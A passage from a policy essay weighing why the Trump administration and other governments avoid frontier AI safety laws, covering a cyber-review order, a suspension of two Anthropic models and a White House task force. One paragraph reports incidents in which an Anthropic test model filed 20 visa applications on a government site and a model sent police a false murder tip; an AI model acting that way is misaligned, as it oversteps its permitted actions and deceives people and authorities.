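Twelve days later Trump signed a nearly identical order, the main change being that the review was cut from 90 days to 30. The signed order rules out any mandatory licensing or preclearance, but the May draft did too, so the people who called him didn't win that exclusion.

The order is still more than a government that saw no danger would have issued. It directs the National Security Agency to decide which models the scheme covers, partly through classified tests of hacking ability. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as more far-reaching than any earlier federal intervention in the industry. President Biden's 2023 order made developers share test results but didn't ask them to hand over the models themselves. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order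 on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that White House officials wrote the order because new models such as Anthropic's Mythos could find major flaws in software. Anthropic first showed Mythos, to a limited group, in April. So officials who had dismissed AI safety as "hand-wringing" changed their policy within two months of seeing evidence. This is what we would expect if they had sincerely doubted the danger, though they changed the policy only for hacking.

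Cutting the review fits an objection about cost well, because delay is usually the most expensive part of a safety rule. For a model that would earn $2 billion in its first year, 60 extra days delay about $330 million in sales. But the scheme is voluntary, so a company that found 90 days too long could have refused. Shortening the review matters much more if companies don't expect to be able to refuse. Adam Thierer, who defends permissionless innovation, suspects they don't, and calls the order's voluntarism a "continuing fiction".

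The donor explanation also fits, since Musk spent more than $250 million helping Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 elections. But Musk and Zuckerberg also run companies that build frontier models and would have had to wait for the reviews, so they had good information about the harm to industry as well as influence. An observer could tell the two explanations apart only if a company without access to Trump had made the same complaint and Trump had ignored it.

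Sovereignty explained the Utah letter, but it doesn't explain why the White House gave up two-thirds of a review period that its own agencies would have controlled.

### The suspension of two Anthropic models

Later in June, the administration suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks. It had to use export-control law because, as Garekar explains, no American law deals specifically with AI safety.

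Suppose, for illustration, that a company has $20 billion in annual sales and earns half of that from its best models. Suspending those models for two weeks would hold up about $380 million in sales, more than 200 times the $1.6 million that The Future Society's estimate implies for complying with the EU's rules on one model. A government that opposed safety measures simply because they burden American companies wouldn't do this.

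A government that thought the models were harmless would not have imposed the suspension either. But the danger it was responding to was that people would misuse the models to break into computers. Three months later Trump said that "the robots are not going to be taking over the world". Someone can consistently believe that people will misuse AI and not believe that AI will take over. The suspension is therefore strong evidence against the idea that the administration sees no serious risk in AI, but only weak evidence against the idea that it doesn't believe humans could lose control of AI.

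Another possibility is that the White House was punishing Anthropic, a company it disliked, which had supported SB 53 and paid for campaigns in favour of safety rules. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release, which makes a grudge against Anthropic a less likely explanation, though it treated OpenAI more gently.

The suspension also shows that the administration is willing to halt a model, even though it refuses to create a legal power specifically for doing so. The president keeps more discretion by using a power created for other purposes and negotiating privately than he would have under a statute. Trump made a similar point in September, when he wrote that the only safeguard the country needs is a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

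### The Super Intelligence Force

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for national rules in September. If the administration had opposed rules because of their cost to those companies, its opposition should have softened. Instead, Trump called the fears about AI a hoax, then on 29 September signed the voluntary White House Accord with six companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that at the signing Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

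Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three other officials, and it has 120 days to recommend a role for the federal government. At first Clayton gave the usual reasons for doing little. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). He had also rejected a pause and argued that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can already deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

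Then, on 9 October, Anthropic told the task force about incidents it had discovered in late September. One of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, and an Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The task force's leaders replied that all AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) print the whole statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and note that it doesn't explain how the government would enforce the demand or punish a company that ignored it, so the demand is not yet a binding safety measure.

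Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the directive a rare attempt by this administration to exert more power over developers. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that at its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers but didn't discuss any new laws or rules. Two days later, Clayton said in an interview that the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk (2026) reports that the task force was considering mandatory incident reporting, and that Clayton wanted to avoid holding developers back.

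Eight months earlier, the White House had said that a bill giving companies 15 days to report an incident was unfixable. Now it wanted them to report immediately. The cost of reporting hadn't fallen in between, so cost alone can't explain the change.

Evidence might explain the change. By October the public knew about the attack on Hugging Face and several later incidents, so a sincere sceptic could have changed position. But the timing is odd, because the July attack by hundreds of agents on a private company didn't prompt a demand of this kind when the details came out in August. The demand came after 20 visa applications, although the State Department hadn't processed any of them and said nobody had hacked its systems. The incidents may simply have accumulated, or officials may react more strongly when a model interferes with the government itself, which would fit the sovereignty explanation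 better. The elections were also less than four weeks away.

The task force has since put some dates on the accord. Its members met the six companies on 3 December, and the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by that January date. The dates make it easier to notice when a company breaks its promise, but nobody can fine it for doing so.

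### Why neither reason explains the American record

A rough calculation shows how far these cases can narrow down which reason a government is acting on. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that cost, disbelief and sovereignty are equally likely to be the reason, then estimates how probable each of the first three cases would be under each one. The percentages in the first three rows are invented.

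| | Cost | Disbelief | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the Utah letter | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Chance of cutting the review to 30 days | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of suspending the models | 30% | 5% | 50% |
| Probability of the reason after all three | 50% | 8% | 42% |

To get the last row, the observer multiplies the three figures in each column and divides each product by the sum of the products. Disbelief ends up with a low probability, mainly because of the suspension. Cost and sovereignty end up close together because the Utah letter counts against cost and the shortened review counts against sovereignty. If the chance of the suspension under cost were 20% instead of 30%, sovereignty would lead by 50% to 40%. These cases alone therefore don't justify confidence about the administration's single true motive.

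The White House probably has more than one motive. The record makes more sense if it believes in the danger of hacking but not of a takeover, dislikes anything that delays American products, and wants to keep decisions about AI for itself. The Utah letter then follows from the wish to control the rules, the shortened review from the dislike of delay, and the suspension from the fear of hacking. But an explanation with three motives will fit the record more easily than one with a single motive, so the good fit is weaker evidence than it looks.

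For people who want safety laws, the combination implies that more evidence about loss of control might persuade the White House that a danger exists without persuading it to accept state laws, and that a cheaper state bill might achieve nothing. The White House would have the fewest objections to a federal incident-reporting law that caused little delay.

Donors probably matter a little, but AI money now comes from both sides of the debate over regulation. Two AI political committees, one with ties to OpenAI and the other to Anthropic, put a combined $1.3 million into Utah's congressional primaries, according to KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard* (2026). Donations can therefore explain the policy only if one side's money has more influence.

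Party identity explains little. Gehrke (2026) reports in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* that in September Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, asked Congress for a national framework with whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports. Both were among the main parts of the Utah bill that the White House had opposed. Loyalty to Trump personally may matter more. After the memo, the Republican speaker of Utah's House said he understood the administration's concerns.

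### Britain, Canada, Australia, India and Japan

Other governments without a frontier safety law give different reasons for it.

| Country | Main official statement | Reason it gives | Kind of argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Burnham's *We need to draw a line in the sand* and the cyber security amendment (2026) | The danger is serious, and countries should deal with it together | Accepts the danger and relies mostly on voluntary action |
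| Canada | Speech by AI minister Evan Solomon (June 2025) | Earlier policy put too much weight on warnings and regulation | Cost |
| Australia | *National AI Plan* (December 2025) | Existing laws are a strong foundation | Existing law |
| India | *India AI Governance Guidelines* (November 2025) | Existing laws cover many of the risks, and innovation should normally come before restraint | Existing law and cost |
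| Japan | AI Promotion Act (May 2025) and *AI Basic Plan* (December 2025) | Japan is behind in AI and needs to promote it while managing the risks | Cost and existing law |

None of the five denies that AI is dangerous. India's guidelines even list loss of control as a risk. The American president's use of the word "hoax" is therefore unusual among governments that have declined to pass frontier safety laws.

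Only the British statements came after the attack on Hugging Face. The other four governments took these positions in 2025, so the documents help explain why they did so, but not how they reacted to the events of 2026. Canada's position is the most likely to have changed, because Solomon was about to start work on a new national strategy.

Australia is the clearest case of a government whose stated reason is probably not its real one. In January 2024 it said that existing laws didn't do enough to prevent harm from AI before it happened. That September it proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses and general-purpose models. In its December 2025 plan, it dropped the guardrails and relied on existing law, with a new AI Safety Institute to watch for gaps. Existing law had changed little in the meantime, but the economic advice had changed. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission,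 the government's economic adviser, asked it to pause the guardrails and estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over ten years. Economic cost therefore looks like the real reason, though a new industry minister had also taken over in May 2025.

Britain's position is hard to explain by either cost or disbelief. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. It won the election, and its leaders have described the danger in increasingly strong terms, but by December 2026 they still hadn't introduced the bill. Ministers haven't argued that publishing a safety plan would be expensive. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that they had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. If that is the main reason, British policy depends more on American policy than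 on evidence or cost, and a British bill should follow soon after an American one. But ministers proposed the October amendment on AI incidents after the summer's events, which suggests that evidence has some effect too.

Canada's previous government had proposed an AI law with penalties, but the bill died in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended. In explaining the new approach, Solomon also pointed out that the United States and China had little interest in constraints. This argument about foreign rivals should lose most of its force if the United States adopts its own rules.

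India and Japan come closer to acting on the reasons they give. India's guidelines ask for assessments based on evidence of harm in India, and in February 2026 the government imposed binding rules on labelling AI-generated images and video, which had already harmed many Indians. It therefore accepts duties where it sees evidence of harm, which is consistent with its stated position. Japan's law lets officials investigate harmful uses of AI and advise the companies involved, but it contains no penalties for refusing to cooperate. A government worried about cost would accept duties this light, and Japan passed them before any major incident.

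### Polls and the midterm elections

Opposing AI rules is unpopular in the United States. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin, a podcast host who supports stronger rules, reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He adds that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. He doesn't name the pollsters, but the first result closely matches a Gallup survey from spring 2025. If Gallup is the source, most Americans already supported keeping safety rules a year before the major incidents.

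Such polls show what people prefer but not how much they care, since a voter can want safety rules and still vote on the price of food. The elections of 3 November 2026 give slightly better evidence of how strongly voters feel. Crowell & Moring reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres.

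The exit poll question is less informative than it seems, because it combines AI with data centres. Someone angry about electricity bills or noise from a nearby data centre would give the same answer as someone afraid of extinction, and so would someone who wants more data centres for the jobs. Wiblin himself thinks AI was only the fourth or fifth most important cause of the Republican defeat.

Fiefia's career since the Utah letter offers limited evidence about whether defying the White House on AI hurts Republicans politically. In June he challenged a sitting state senator in a Republican primary and won with 69.5% of the vote. Many things affect local races, so this doesn't prove that his AI bill helped him, but the White House's opposition evidently didn't ruin his political career.

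The unpopularity of a position can also be evidence about motive. A politician who keeps an unpopular position probably has a strong reason, whether a conviction or an obligation to someone. Trump kept his until October and then moved in small steps, first with the demand for incident reports and then, after the elections, with his talk of "moderate regulations" alongside China. That sequence fits a response to voters about as well as a response to evidence. The Constitution bars him from another term, so pressure from voters reaches him mainly through Republicans in Congress.

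They may not face enough of it to override him. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives, so a bill backed by every Democrat would still need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. According to Lau and colleagues, a new bipartisan caucus on AI safety has only a little over two dozen members. Wiblin thinks incident reporting and whistleblower protection might get enough votes.

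### How far conduct reveals motive

Officials in the same government can disagree. On 3 October Axios published an interview in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called warnings of existential risk alarmist and said he wanted the industry to police itself, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. Six days later Clayton's task force told the industry that reporting was not optional. Both men may have been sincere. If so, American policy depends partly on which official the president listened to last, and anyone who looks for a single underlying reason will see a pattern that isn't there.

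Some of the best evidence is also second-hand. The account of the phone calls in May comes from press reports, and the people on those calls have reasons to exaggerate or play down their influence. Inaction is even harder to interpret, because a government may want to act but lack the legal power. Before June, few people would have guessed that export-control law could be used to take a chatbot off the market.

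The Super Intelligence Force's recommendations, due in the first half of February 2027, should provide better evidence of the administration's reasons. If the administration's main concern is cost, the task force should support a federal law on incident reporting, which would cost companies little and delay nothing. If it proposes only another voluntary scheme, after a year of incidents and with companies asking for rules, cost will be a much less believable explanation.

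Congress could provide an even clearer test with the FRONTIER Act, whose two versions differ on whether stricter state laws survive. If Trump would sign a bill that requires incident reporting and overrides state laws, but veto one that has the same requirement and leaves state laws in place, he objects either to the patchwork of state laws or to losing control of the rules. Congress could find out which by sending him a bill that sets a single national standard that the courts enforce and the White House can't waive.
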